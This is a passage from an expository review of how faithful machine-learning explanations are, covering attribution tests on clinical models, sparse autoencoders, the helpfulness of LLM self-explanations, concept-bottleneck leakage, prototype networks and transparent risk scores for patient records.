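This score depends both on what the network relies on and on whether the map represents it correctly. If the network relies on the scanner mark, a faithful map would highlight the corner and score zero, while an unfaithful map that highlighted the lung could score close to 1. A low score could therefore be the fault of either the network or the map. A high score is also ambiguous, because most of what radiologists outline is conspicuous, so a method that simply highlights conspicuous areas may agree with them. *From Plausible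 to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) classifies comparisons with human explanations as tests of plausibility, and adds that experts often explain the same decision differently, so one person's explanation isn't a fixed standard even for plausibility. Overlap is still worth measuring if a product is meant to show doctors where an abnormality is, because the location is then the prediction and the outline is the correct answer.

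Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, used removal tests instead. They worked with MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, and trained three networks on each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. One network was recurrent, meaning that it processes events in order, one was a transformer, which relies on attention, and one was the recurrent network with an attention layer added. For about 1,000 samples per task, they measured how far the predicted probability fell when they removed the features an attribution ranked as relevant, and how far it fell when they removed those ranked as irrelevant. The overall score was

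$$\text{fall without relevant features} \times (1 - \text{fall without irrelevant features})$$

If the probability falls by 0.30 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, the score is 0.285. A good attribution makes the first drop large and the second small.

Integrated gradients and SHAP beat a random ranking on all nine combinations of network and task. LIME and DeepLIFT, a faster relative of integrated gradients, each lost to the random ranking on three of the nine. GIM, a newer method designed for attention in large language models, lost on two. A method that weights attention scores by their gradients gave the best results. It applies only to the six combinations with attention, where it beat the random ranking every time and integrated gradients four times. Raw attention weights have a poor reputation as explanations, but this method combines them with information about how the output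 responds to changes in them.

The methods also differed in speed. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality data would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated gradients was about a third faster than LIME, and the attention method was roughly 15 times faster than integrated gradients. Fan and colleagues suggest adding attention to recurrent networks for this reason and say that it does not harm performance. In their results, however, the AUC fell with the extra layer from 0.958 to 0.944 for death and from 0.860 to 0.845 for ketoacidosis, though other measures of the mortality predictions barely changed or improved.

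Integrated gradients did well here but did worse than randomly chosen pixels in the remove-and-retrain benchmark. The two studies used very different data, but they also used different tests. Fan and colleagues removed features without retraining, and in Hooker and colleagues' experiments integrated gradients also appeared to work until they retrained the model. The clinical result is therefore good evidence that integrated gradients finds features whose removal changes this network's output. It is weaker evidence that the network relied on those features in the intact record, because a record with many events deleted may be as unlike the network's training data as a photograph with most of its pixels missing.

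LIME's poor results may partly reflect the study's limit of 200 altered copies of the record per explanation. More copies might have made LIME more reliable but also slower, and it was already too slow for a large hospital, so the recommendation against it probably still holds in practice.

### Language models

In a large language model, words in the input are often less interesting than what happens inside. At each layer, the model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite such a list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

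$$z \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $z$ is the model's list of numbers, each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern called a feature, $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Most of the $a_i$ are zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name, such as praise or a place. This is a post-hoc method because the language model doesn't change. Features can be more meaningful units for an attribution than single words.

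*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested attributions to these features in GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell positive from negative film reviews using the features, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

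Features with larger SHAP scores tended to have larger effects, but only weakly. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a small neural network. SHAP didn't predict the direction of the effect, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. The linear probe's weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

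The result on direction is partly due to how the score is calculated. For a linear probe, the average SHAP score that Xie and Al-Moubayed used equals the feature's weight times the difference between its average activity in the test sentences and in a reference set of 100 sentences. Both sets come from the same collection, so this difference is mostly due to chance. A feature with a weight of 2 and an average activity of 0.50 in the test sentences would score −0.04 if its reference average were 0.52, and +0.04 if it were 0.48. SHAP scores for individual sentences avoid this problem and predicted direction somewhat better, but the correlations were still only about 0.1.

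Another problem is that the SHAP scores explain the probe, while the interventions changed GPT-2. SHAP is exact for the linear probe, so the weak correlations mean that what matters to the probe is a poor guide to what matters to the language model, not that SHAP misdescribed the probe. This is a useful warning because researchers often train probes to learn about the underlying model.

Agreement between methods was not a reliable sign of faithfulness either. In the neural-network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, well above their correlations with the measured effects. Methods often agree less than this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

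In another part of the experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew the source of each change in sentiment. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP separated the features that had changed from those that hadn't with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the only emotional word in a sentence, the AUC was 0.52, close to chance. They suggest that a deletion causes small changes in many features, each too small to detect.

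Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that random baselines match trained sparse autoencoders on some of the usual metrics, so the dictionaries these autoencoders learn may be less informative than they look. If a dictionary that was never properly fitted to the model scores as well as one that was, the score can't be evidence that the features reflect what the model learned. Tests that randomise an image network's weights use the same logic. Other metrics may still distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones, so the finding challenges particular claims about sparse autoencoders without proving that the method is useless.

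Language models can also be asked to explain themselves. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and give its reasons. A second model, acting as the observer, then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

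$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the observer's accuracy rises from 75% to 82.5%, the explanation has provided 30% of the possible improvement. The similar cases came from real datasets and differed from the original in at most two features, so the test avoids the unnatural inputs that are a problem for removal tests. This is especially useful with language models. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that these models may still predict a text's sentiment after every emotional word is removed, and may change their answer because of a missing comma.

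Explanations helped observers predict the behavior of all 18 models, which included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The gain was between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. It varied widely by subject, from 43% for predicting diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and its explanation was that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. It swerved when the men and women changed places, although the numbers were still equal.

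An explanation could help an observer simply by being sensible, even if it reflects nothing about the model that wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues swapped in explanations from other models that had given the same answer, and these worked nearly as well. For the GPT-5 models, for example, the share of possible improvement was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models. In every family of models, a model's own explanations did better, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. That is some evidence against Herrewijnen and colleagues' view that language models have no access to the processes behind their answers. But most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply by giving plausible reasons for the same answer.

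### Uses the tests support

The best-supported use of an attribution is to raise a suspicion that someone then checks by other means. If a heatmap highlights a hospital tag, an engineer can cover or add the tag and see whether the predictions change, so a false alarm wastes only a little time. For confirming a suspected shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues' work with planted artefacts supports using images that contain the artefact and computing the attribution for the class it is supposed to favour. Looking for something odd in ordinary images is much less likely to work.

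A model may rely on a shortcut even when its attributions reveal nothing suspicious. The shortcut may be a blur that no heatmap displays well, may be absent from the images someone inspected, or may leave traces too faint for a person to see. A regulator should therefore not accept reassuring heatmaps in place of tests on data from other hospitals.

If a method beats a random ranking in removal tests on a particular model, as integrated gradients did on the hospital records, there is some reason to trust its summaries across many patients for that model. A different model or kind of data needs a new test. For images, sensible controls would include an edge detector and a blurred copy of the attribution map, since either can score well without adding any information about the network.

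Explaining a single prediction to the doctor who must act on it is harder, and this is the case Rudin had in mind. Most of these experiments report averages over many inputs, and the methods that did well on average still sometimes failed. A doctor looking at one patient's heatmap would need to know the chance that this map is wrong, which none of the tests provides.

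## Experiments testing whether built-in explanations are faithful

Rudin recommends transparent models over unreliable heatmaps because a transparent model's explanation is the calculation that produces its prediction. This assumes both that the explanation is part of the computation and that people have labelled its parts correctly. A network may compute its diagnosis from a number labelled "swelling" and still mislead its users if that number also depends on something else.

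The names in a model's explanation can be trusted when they refer to measured inputs such as age. Concept bottlenecks and prototype networks learn the named quantities during training, so researchers have to test whether the names match what the model learned.

### Leakage in concept bottlenecks

As Koh and colleagues point out, a concept bottleneck model's prediction depends on the image only through the concept values. But each value is usually a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than whether the concept is present.

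Suppose a network estimates from a photograph whether a patient's knee is swollen, and a final formula uses the log-odds of that estimate to predict a disease that is more common in women. Joint training can lead the network to score swollen knees 0.96 in women and 0.90 in men. Both scores count as "swollen", so the concept looks perfectly accurate. The lower score raises the concept loss for men from 0.04 to 0.11, but the total loss still falls if information about sex improves the diagnosis enough. The log-odds of the two scores are 3.2 and 2.2. If the formula gives the concept a weight of 1, the predicted odds of disease for a woman with a swollen knee are 2.7 times those for a man with one, but the explanation mentions only swelling.

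Now suppose a man with a swollen knee has a predicted risk of 30%, and his doctor confirms the swelling by setting the concept to "yes". The software cannot enter 1, because the log-odds of 1 are infinite. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the usual workaround of entering a high value from the network's own range, the 95th percentile. Here that would be about 0.96, the score for women. The man's predicted risk rises to 53%, even though the model had already predicted the swelling.

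*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, one of two papers that demonstrated leakage in 2021, tested jointly trained networks on knee X-rays, with only one of the ten concepts in each network. Their typical error in grading arthritis was between 0.44 and 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for a predictor that received the radiologists' own grade for the same concept. The best one-concept network came close to the 0.42 error of the network with all ten concepts. The paper suggested that independent training might be the only way to keep the concepts meaningful.

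Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even under sequential training, which fixes the concept estimates before training the second network. They used images of handwritten digits other than 4 and 5, with the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", so both concepts were false for every image. The second network, given only the two concept probabilities, could still tell odd digits from even ones 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities varied with how close each image was to being classified as a 4 or a 5, which provided information about which digit it was.

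In another experiment, the outcome was positive when at least two of three independent facts were true. Two of the facts settle the outcome only when they agree, so a predictor given their true values had an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained network with units for just those two facts reached 0.999, so it must have passed information about the third fact through those units. Adding an unlabelled unit for the third fact didn't solve the problem, because the network did not reliably encode the fact there.

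Heatmaps suggest that concepts can also depend on the wrong part of an image. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, the map for a wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the map for leg colour missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that a network can make a prediction about a part of a bird, such as its bill, without visual information from that part. Heatmaps are weaker evidence because they can themselves be unfaithful, but these results are expected from the bird data, since its labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph.

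Because of leakage, a bottleneck's accuracy is poor evidence that its concepts matter. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) considers concepts that are random weighted sums of the numbers a network uses to represent an image. If there are 500 numbers, about 500 random sums are enough to preserve the differences between classes, so meaningless concepts can support accurate predictions. The paper instead proposes a tree of decisions, each with its own concepts. Every branching point would then need about 500 random concepts, so the same total number of random concepts would be much less useful.

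### Measures of leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned these demonstrations into a measurement. They compare what the network's estimate of a concept reveals about the outcome with what the true concept reveals:

$$\text{leakage}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome $y$, and $I(c_i, y)$ is how much learning the true concept $c_i$ reduces it. The hat marks the network's estimate. If knowing the true swelling removes 20% of the uncertainty about a diagnosis and knowing the network's swelling score removes 35%, the leakage is 0.15. A companion score measures how much the estimated concepts reveal about one another beyond what the true concepts do.

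To test the leakage scores, researchers replaced all of a network's concept estimates with the true values and checked its accuracy. Two of their networks for synthetic images had gotten essentially every concept and every final answer right. With the true values, one stayed accurate, but the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points below that of a final step trained on true concepts. Its concepts had already been right, so the replacement only rounded its estimates to exactly 0 or 1, which erased the information hidden in the decimals. The leakage scores distinguished the two networks, which ordinary accuracy figures could not do.

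Across eight datasets, the correlation between the main leakage score and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an older score. The main score's weakest correlation was on photographs of skin lesions, the only medical data in the comparison. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy loss between networks, so a hospital should still test corrections directly.

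In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) measure leakage by how much better a classifier predicts the outcome when it has the network's concept estimates as well as the true concepts. On synthetic data, this measure generally fell as they reduced the leakage. However, it depended on the choice of classifier and was sometimes negative, which is impossible for the quantity it estimates.

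Parisini and colleagues also looked for the causes of leakage. Removing concepts from the list increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a weighted sum as the final step when the task needed a more complicated function increased it in 7 of 9. Designers choose a weighted sum to make the last step readable, but if the outcome depends on the concepts in a complicated way, training can push the complexity into the concept scores, where nobody can read it. Giving the concept loss more weight reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

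The strictest remedy is to round every concept to yes or no and train the final step on true values. In the swelling example, 0.96 and 0.90 both become 1, and the final step cannot learn that the decimals indicate sex. Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in networks of this kind. Almudévar and colleagues propose a gentler remedy, a penalty that pulls a concept's unit towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent, regardless of what else is in the image. They also add random noise to the units, which makes small differences hard to use. Like any penalty, this one does not guarantee that leakage will be eliminated.

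### The dispute over benign leakage

Preventing leakage can make a model much less accurate if its list of concepts omits important ones. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a network that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list. During training, the network may learn to encode signs of spread in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade. Parisini and colleagues conclude that if nobody can supply the missing concepts, the data are unsuitable for a concept-based model.

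Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that banning leakage would make these models impractical, because real concept lists are usually incomplete. The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localization. Sufficiency means that the leaked part contains everything the image reveals about the outcome that the listed concepts miss. Localization means that the information about each concept sits in the component that changes when someone corrects that concept. Signs of spread could then go into separate, unnamed units, while the tumour-grade score would represent only tumour grade. To encourage benign leakage, training adds a second outcome loss, computed after replacing every concept with its true value.

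Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A leaky network, which had 500 additional unnamed units, identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a strict, independently trained network without them. Both recognised the concepts about equally well. For each species, the two networks shared an average of 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights. Two strict networks with different random seeds shared 4.5, while a leaky network trained without the added loss shared only 2.0 with the strict one.

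These results show that leakage need not distort how a network uses its named concepts, but not that those concepts explain its predictions. Even if the five largest weights match, hundreds of smaller ones may add up to more. The leaky network was also right about at least a quarter of all the birds where the strict one was wrong, so the unnamed units must often have been decisive. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but argues that a strict network can't fully explain the outcome from an incomplete list of concepts either. That is true of the outcome, but only the strict network's concepts fully account for its prediction, even when that prediction is wrong.

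The benign-leakage proposal also has a problem with corrections. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that correcting a concept can do any amount of harm even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

Correcting a concept can make a prediction worse. Suppose a network never detects swelling under a bandage, but its unnamed units detect bandages, and every bandaged patient in the training data had a swollen knee. Training can make up for the missed swelling by adding 2 to the log-odds for a bandage, the same amount it adds for swelling. A bandaged patient then correctly gets a predicted risk of 50%. If a doctor notices the swelling and corrects the concept, the network adds another 2 for the same swelling, which raises the predicted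 risk to 88%.

Verghese and colleagues measured how correcting concepts affects predictions on bird photographs, using 80 lists of 50 concepts and correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's added loss, correcting all the concepts improved the predictions on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for any single correction that increases the loss reduced this to 51.4% and barely changed accuracy.

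The 91.2% includes cases of very slight harm. The average increase in loss at the worst point was 0.0054, and the further penalty reduced it to 0.0004. But these are averages over many photographs, so they can hide serious harm to individual predictions. A doctor would correct a few concepts that looked wrong instead of working through a random list, and these results don't show whether that is safer.

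Both sides rely mainly on the same dataset of bird images. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found it in 72 of 123 papers on concept bottlenecks. They list noisy, missing and subjective labels among its faults, and note that correcting its concepts has no clear practical purpose. To separate faults in the design from those in the data, they generate pictures of robots whose type follows a known rule. The case for benign leakage in medicine still needs a comparable test on patients, using corrections that a clinician would make in practice.

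### Similarity in prototype networks

A prototype network computes its prediction from similarity scores, so "this looks like that" describes a real step of the calculation. The description is accurate only if the image parts the network scores as similar also look similar to people. Chen and colleagues reported that the image patches closest to a prototype generally show the same feature, such as the head of a black-footed albatross.

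In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) took photographs in which the network had correctly matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's head. They changed pixels in selected patches by at most 3% of the brightness range, too little for people to see. In one example, the network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity score. It still named the right species, so an accuracy test would not have caught the error.

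Deliberately designed noise can fool most neural networks, but a hospital may never encounter it. In the paper's other experiment, which is closer to ordinary practice, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen when images come from different sources. When they tested the network on uncompressed photographs of those species, similarity scores fell sharply and accuracy dropped. The network had been relying partly on traces of compression, while its explanation displayed matching parts of birds. A heatmap fails in the same way when it highlights the lung but the network depends on a scanner mark, except that here the explanation is part of the computation. Training on altered images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

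Later work has improved prototypes without closing this gap. Elhadri and colleagues describe a network for ankle fractures whose prototypes correspond to types in a standard clinical classification. They also describe methods that let people remove or reweight bad prototypes, but these work poorly when a prototype mixes several things. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) therefore splits mixed prototypes with help from users. In its example with artificial birds, one prototype is split into a prototype of a red wing with a leg and another of a leg alone, so the first still combines two parts. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) lists newer tools, including scores for the consistency and stability of prototypes and a method that examines why a network treats two patches as similar. These tools explain the similarity score post hoc, so they need the same faithfulness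 tests as other post-hoc explanations.

### Readability of additive models and risk scores

Risk scores and additive models avoid the problem of names when their inputs are measured quantities. But their exact contributions can still give a misleading picture of the patient. If a dataset records the same blood pressure twice, a model can learn a steeply rising curve for one copy and a falling curve for the other that largely cancel. Each curve accurately describes the model, but a doctor who looked at only one would get the wrong idea about blood pressure. Correlated features cause a milder version of this problem, and equally accurate models, like equally good scorecards, can divide a shared effect differently.

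The number of graphs is another obstacle. By default, the explainable boosting machine in Koike's comparison can use five times as many feature pairs as there are features. For a diabetes dataset with 21 features, a reader could face 21 curves and 105 maps of feature pairs. Adding the maps raised the AUC from 0.829 to 0.831, and a logistic regression with no curves reached 0.825. On this dataset, a hospital could drop most of the graphs with almost no loss in AUC.

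Koike's own model of survival on the Titanic has only three maps. For one passenger, the constant and the three contributions add up to log-odds of −1.92, or a 13% chance of survival. Nearly all of that total comes from a map that lowers the predicted chances of adults in third class, an effect anyone can compare with the historical record. But the model splits the advantage of being a woman between two maps, one peaking for women in first class and the other for women without a spouse or sibling on board, so neither shows the whole effect. Koike leaves for future work whether different sets of maps could produce the same predictions.

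### What each constraint guarantees

Rudin's premise is most secure where the names exist before training and training cannot change what they refer to. It becomes less secure as the network learns more of its own vocabulary:

| Type of model | What its design guarantees | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Short risk score | Every step is visible and uses measured inputs | Whether equally good scores use other inputs |
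| Additive model | The contributions add up exactly | Whether people can read the graphs, and how correlated inputs share effects |
| Yes-or-no concepts, trained independently | Only the listed answers reach the final step | Whether the answers are right, and what they depend on |
| Graded concepts | The prediction passes through the named units | What else the units carry |
| Named concepts with unnamed units | People can change the named concepts | How much the unnamed units decide, and whether corrections help |
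| Prototypes | The similarity scores produce the prediction | What the network treats as similar |

A buyer can run some of these tests without retraining the model. For a concept bottleneck, the buyer can round the concept scores to yes or no and measure accuracy again. A large drop suggests leakage, although some of it may come from losing real uncertainty about borderline cases. For a prototype network, the buyer can save the same images at a different quality, or use images of the same anatomy from another scanner, and check whether the similarity scores change.

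## Accuracy comparisons on patient records

Rudin's rule bars a black box only where a transparent model performs equally well, so researchers need to measure how often that happens. Her accuracy claim is strongest for data like patient records. In most careful comparisons, the best transparent model comes within about 0.03 AUC of the best black box, and sometimes it scores higher. The gap often depends on which models the researchers compared and what the records measure.

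### Pneumonia and the asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best. Their AUC was 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and they led by about 0.02 on another. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients.

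Another method in the project produced readable rules, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the researchers wanted to use the predictions to decide whom to admit, so following this rule could have led hospitals to send asthmatics home.

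The researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma problem in a neural network, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatics. They worried more about similar errors they had no way to find. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

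Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets two decades later with additive models. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% died, and describes each with 46 features. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352, using the same split as the original project. They also predicted readmission within 30 days at a large hospital, with 195,901 patients for training, 100,823 for testing and 3,956 features. The AUCs were:

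| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

A random forest averages many large decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. The additive model with pairs beat the random forest by 0.012 on pneumonia and practically tied with boosted trees on readmission.

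The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures. With about 470 deaths in the pneumonia test set, a standard formula gives an uncertainty of roughly ±0.02 for each AUC. The differences between models are more certain because every model was tested on the same patients, but a lead of 0.01 could still be partly due to chance. *GAM Changer* (2021) reports a similar result on the same dataset, with 0.853 for an additive model, 0.850 for XGBoost (a program for boosted trees) and 0.845 for a random forest. The safest reading is that the models were about equally accurate, which is all Rudin's rule requires.

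The additive model's lead over logistic regression comes partly from how the researchers prepared the data. Doctors had divided each continuous measurement into ranges for the logistic regression, including ten for age. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of its lead.

The additive model found the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect this is because these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care. Nobody had noticed these two patterns in the 1990s. According to the AAAS talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network probably contained similar patterns, but the rule-based system had produced no rules about chest pain or heart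 disease that would have revealed them.

The graphs also showed oddities in the records. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 because the dataset contained no patients in that range. Staff had apparently recorded all normal and unmeasured heart rates as 0, the value for 91% of patients. The age curve jumped at 67 and 86 and fell after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and that the fall probably reflects the small number of very old patients. *GAM Changer* reports that XGBoost and the random forest contain the same kind of age pattern, but it is harder to see in those models.

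To repair the model, an expert can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) sets the term to zero, which gives asthmatics an average risk, and calls this conservative because their true risk without special care may be above average. Editing the asthma term may not remove the whole pattern, because many asthmatics could also have a record of chronic lung disease, and the term for that disease lowers the predicted risk as well. An expert therefore has to look for related terms.

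This kind of error raises a model's measured accuracy, so an accuracy comparison cannot reveal it. Asthmatics in the test set did die less often, so a model that ranks them as low-risk gets a higher AUC than one that a doctor has corrected. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a talk that the uncorrected model would suit a health insurer, who wants to predict what will happen under normal care, but that it needs correcting before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

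The asthma case is good evidence that reading a whole model can reveal dangers that testing misses, but weaker evidence that only a transparent model can reveal them. A hospital that already suspected a problem with asthma could check a boosted-tree model by computing SHAP scores for every asthmatic patient, using a tool that did not exist in the 1990s. The advantage of the additive model is that a doctor can look through all 56 of its terms without knowing beforehand what to suspect.

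That advantage shrinks as the number of features grows. The readmission model has more than 4,400 terms, which nobody will read through, so Caruana and colleagues show the six largest contributions for each of three patients. The model predicted a 93% readmission risk for one patient, mainly because of 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. The list is exact and useful for that patient, but an error like the asthma rule could go unnoticed in a term that nobody looks at.

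### A gap of 0.01 in 1,000 patients

An AUC gap of 0.01 means that the better model correctly ranks one more pair of patients out of 100, where each pair has one patient with the outcome and one without. Doctors make decisions about individual patients, so interpreting the gap requires comparing the decisions each model would lead to at some cutoff.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will die, and the risk scores of those who die and those who survive follow bell curves of equal width. If a hospital sets the cutoff so that 180 of the 900 survivors trigger a false alarm, a model with an AUC of 0.85 will flag about 73 of the 100 patients who die, and a model with an AUC of 0.86 will flag about 75. If the hospital instead sets the cutoff to flag 80 of those patients, the first model will produce about 240 false alarms and the second about 222.

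A gap of 0.01 therefore affects about two of the 100 people who will die. If only 10 in 1,000 patients have the outcome, it affects one in every 5,000 patients. Whether this matters depends on what the hospital can do for the people it flags, and on whether doctors correct more errors than that when they can read the model, neither of which the AUC measures.

### Intensive care

The risk scores that Zhu and colleagues trained with GroupFasterRisk compete with scores that hospitals already use. They trained on MIMIC III, a database of intensive-care records, with 30,238 patients and 49 candidate variables. They then tested the scores on eICU, a separate database from other hospitals. The AUCs for predicting death in hospital were:

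| Score | Variables | MIMIC III | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 ± 0.008 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.813 ± 0.007 | 0.844 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 ± 0.009 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.836 ± 0.006 | 0.859 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.858 ± 0.008 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IV | 142 | – | 0.871 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | – | 0.873 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across five test samples. MIMIC III lacks the admission diagnoses that APACHE IV needs, so the researchers could compute that score only on eICU.

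The MIMIC III comparison favours the new scores because Zhu and colleagues fitted them to patients from the same database, while the older formulas stayed fixed. The eICU comparison is fairer. The 15-variable score's lead over SAPS II fell from 0.041 on MIMIC III to 0.015 on eICU, so much of the original lead came from training on similar patients. The 40-variable score was slightly behind APACHE IV on eICU, but it needs far fewer measurements, which leaves fewer chances for missing values and typing errors.

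OASIS, SAPS II and APACHE are not black boxes, so beating them doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses by being transparent. Zhu and colleagues also trained random forests and boosted trees on the same 49 variables. They describe their risk scores as on par with these black boxes, but the random forests had the highest AUC. The random forests used about a million parameters, compared with at most 82 for the risk scores.

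The choice of variables also mattered. Zhu and colleagues trained five kinds of model on the 14 variables their algorithm had picked, and every one had a higher AUC than with the OASIS variables. A hospital that replaces a simple score with a black box and adds better variables at the same time could easily credit the black box with an improvement that came from the variables.

AUC is not enough because it depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it would not change if the model doubled every patient's predicted odds of dying. Calibration measures whether the predicted risks are right, for instance whether about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% die. A rough check is to divide the number of deaths by the number the model predicted. In the same study, this ratio on MIMIC III was 0.485 for SAPS II, which predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred, and 0.996 for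 the 15-variable GroupFasterRisk score.

Among women in eICU, APACHE IV predicted about 40% too many deaths, while the 40-variable score predicted almost exactly the right number. A doctor advising a family about a patient's risk of death would be better off with the 40-variable score, despite its slightly lower AUC. But transparency does not guarantee calibration, since SAPS II is as transparent as the new scores and is still miscalibrated. Old scores tend to overestimate deaths because care has improved since they were fitted. A hospital can correct much of this by refitting the conversion from points to risk, which leaves the ranking of patients and the AUC unchanged.

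### Falls

Hospital nurses often estimate a patient's risk of falling with the Johns Hopkins Fall Risk Assessment Tool, which adds points for age, medication, mobility and similar items. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) refitted these points to records from three hospitals. They kept the sum, allowed no negative points and required that, for example, an older age band never score less than a younger one. With some extra information from the records, the refitted score had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the current tool and 0.94 for XGBoost.

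The refitted score would help the hospital at the current cutoff for moderate risk. Both versions flagged 95% of high-risk patients there, but refitting reduced false alarms among low-risk patients from 46% to 33%. The refitted score was still less accurate than XGBoost, by 0.03 on the study's own measure. The gap was the same without the extra information (0.90 versus 0.93), so that information does not explain it.

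However, XGBoost's lead is mainly in predicting what nurses do, because Ganjkhanloo and colleagues labelled patients by the care they received rather than by whether they fell. They did so because only 498 of about 54,200 admissions included a fall, and preventive care had presumably stopped many others. Patients counted as high-risk if they received at least six intensive precautions, such as bed alarms or constant observation, in each three-day window over at least half of their stay. Those who received no more than one counted as low-risk, and the researchers left out most of the patients in between.

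The current tool gives five points for a fall in the past six months, but the refitted score gives none. A nurse who saw that would probably object, and would be right to ask whether the labels measure the risk of falling at all. The same oddity would have been much easier to miss in an XGBoost model.

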